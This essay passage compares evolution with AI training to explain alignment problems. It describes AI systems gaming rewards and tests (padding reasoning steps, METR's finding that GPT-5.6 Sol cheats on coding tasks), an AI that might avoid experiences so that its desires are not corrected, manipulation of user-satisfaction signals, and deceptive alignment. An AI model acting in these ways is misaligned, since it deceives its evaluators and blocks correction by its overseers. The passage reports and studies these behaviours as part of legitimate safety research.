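Byrnes proposes a way for this to happen. He agrees that no gene connects a particular set of "death" cells to fear, and he doubts that people are born afraid of death. But genes can build circuits that train others. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, uses compassion as his example. Inherited circuits in the brainstem detect faces, voices and human touch. When they fire, they train another circuit to recognise signs of a person in whatever else the brain is representing at the time. When nobody is present, the second circuit stops learning but still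 responds to those signs, including in thoughts. This is how someone can be distressed by the suffering of imagined faceless aliens whom no human will ever meet.

Imprinting, in which a chick learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees, is a simpler and better-established case of a crude inherited detector that trains a more precise one. Because the inherited detector is crude, a chick may learn to follow a person. Some critics of Turner add that bodily sensations can also provide this training, because the thought of an armed stranger triggers an evolutionarily old fear response in the body. Turner agrees that something like this may happen but asks for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Nobody has traced the complete circuit that Byrnes describes, so his account of compassion remains a hypothesis.

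### Fear of a harm decades away

Smoking usually takes decades to cause lung cancer. If Turner is right, genes can make smoke sting the throat, but they can't attach fear to the idea of cancer. An AI's designer has the same difficulty before training, because no part of the network yet represents a harm thirty years away. The designer can either reward or punish only what sensors and tests detect, or wait until the network has formed the concept and then try to find it there.

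In Miller's view, selection could somehow produce a suitable fear, but only if the harm had caused people to leave fewer descendants over many generations. Cigarettes are too recent for that, and lung cancer mostly kills people who have already had their children. A designer who copied this method would have to train agents over many lifetimes, each long enough for the harm to appear, or simulate the harm accurately.

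In Byrnes's mechanism, a learned circuit can come to react to the thought of cancer from early examples, such as a child's own pain and breathlessness or the sight of a relative falling ill. This requires neither a gene for that specific reaction nor selection over generations of smokers. A designer would need similar early examples, and would also have to decide when the circuit should stop learning. If it kept learning, twenty years of pleasant cigarettes without illness could teach it that smoking is fine.

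### Desires that fit too well or too loosely

Byrnes builds a general account of alignment around this decision. The account concerns a brain-like AI that nobody has built yet, with two learning processes. One learns how the world works, and the other adjusts the system's desires to match its reward function, using something like the temporal-difference rule. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes only a person's knowledge of the world, while trying a new activity and enjoying it also changes their desires.

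The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, a capable system may discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Stopping the adjustment of desires early could prevent this, but he thinks it leads to under-sculpting. The desires then depend on the order in which the system had its experiences, and it has to extend them without help to cases its training never covered. For instance, a system that learned to value human welfare might have to decide whether simulated people count. Its conduct could drift away from what the designers wanted without exploiting any flaw in the reward.

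An agent may also prevent the adjustment. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes. An AI that understood its own training could likewise deliberately avoid experiences that would change its desires, as the agent that refused every bitter fruit did by accident. This would protect good desires from a flawed reward, but it would also protect bad desires from correction.

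In Byrnes's account, compassion avoids part of the problem because its circuit learns only when a person is present. He therefore thinks a safe reward must depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. But he offers no complete solution and doesn't consider this condition sufficient, since curiosity also depends on thoughts and, in his view, makes misalignment worse.

In 2025, the reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver proposed that AI agents should keep learning from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured effects in the world. When human judges score a plan in advance, an agent can't be rewarded for a good idea that they fail to recognise, but it can be if the reward depends on the measured result. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. A second level of learning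 would adjust this combination according to the user's satisfaction, so people could correct a bad reward as they went along.

Measured rewards prevent an agent from earning credit for a plan that only looks good. But heart rate and steps are still proxies for health, and no measurement taken this year includes an injury that will appear in twenty years. Byrnes objects that user satisfaction, which is supposed to correct the reward, is also a signal that a capable agent may learn to control. Adjusting the mixture of measurements also helps only if at least one possible mixture is safe. Silver and Sutton's plan therefore depends on people noticing a bad reward while they can still change it. That seems realistic for an exercise coach, but much less certain for a system that predicts its users' reactions better than they do.

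### Rewarding each step of a solution

Language models already face a delay of this kind when they solve mathematical problems, because the answer may come after hundreds of lines of working. Trainers can reward only a correct answer, or they can use a second model to score each step. The second model learns how to score, but if it stays unchanged during training, the model being trained can't revise the scores, just as an animal can't revise an inherited taste.

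In 2025 Jie Cheng and colleagues compared ways of using such scores. The standard method, which adds up the scores of all the steps to come, made training collapse almost at once because the models learned to produce whatever kind of step scored well. In one case, a model wrote out thoughts about the problem without solving it. The bicycle program that rode in circles had earned its rewards in much the same way.

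Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps. If a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding five padding steps at 0.9 each would raise the sum to 6.5 but leave the minimum at 0.2, so a model would no longer gain by padding. Models trained with the minimum reached about the same accuracy as models rewarded for correct answers, in 30% as many training steps.

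The model still exploited the scores to some extent, but less so when the team also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems. Combining the two produced their best model, which scored 82.5% on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition and averaged 53.3% over five tests. The step scores sped up learning, and the occasional check against the real outcome made it harder for the model to do well on the scores alone.

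### When passing the test is the proxy

A final result can be a proxy too, if a program decides whether the work is correct. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it encountered the proxy problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software for running agents (METR, 2026).

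According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate rose to more than 270 hours when METR counted those runs as successes. The higher estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

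Neither figure measures the model's true ability. The lower one may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. The higher one includes credit for work the model didn't do. Both depend on how much of the cheating METR caught.

The figures also don't show why the model cheats. Its training may have rewarded it for passing tests by any means, which would fit Pope's explanation and Byrnes's idea of desires that match a flawed reward too closely. Or it may have learned a goal that matched its trainers' intentions only in the situations used in training, as the agent that sought red things did. The first problem would call for better checks on what earns a reward, and the second for more varied training.

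### How far evolution is a guide

The comparison between evolution and AI training holds for the basic mechanism. Both processes select agents by their results, but the agents act on internal signals or goals, and doing so may not produce those results.

Evolution is a much weaker guide to how often this will happen in AI or how hard it will be to fix. Trainers can anticipate a change and prepare for it, as Langosco's team did by moving the coin, while natural selection can respond only to conditions that have already occurred. Trainers can also correct the network they intend to use. Today's language models get most of their behaviour from predicting human writing before they receive any rewards, a stage that has no counterpart in evolution.

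These differences make alignment look easier than the evolutionary story suggests, but another makes it look harder, because a capable AI can learn what its trainers are testing for. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that works out the training objective and pursues it only so that training won't change the system's own goal. No animal ever acted to raise its fitness in order to stop selection from changing what it wanted, so human evolution provides no evidence about how likely deceptive alignment is.
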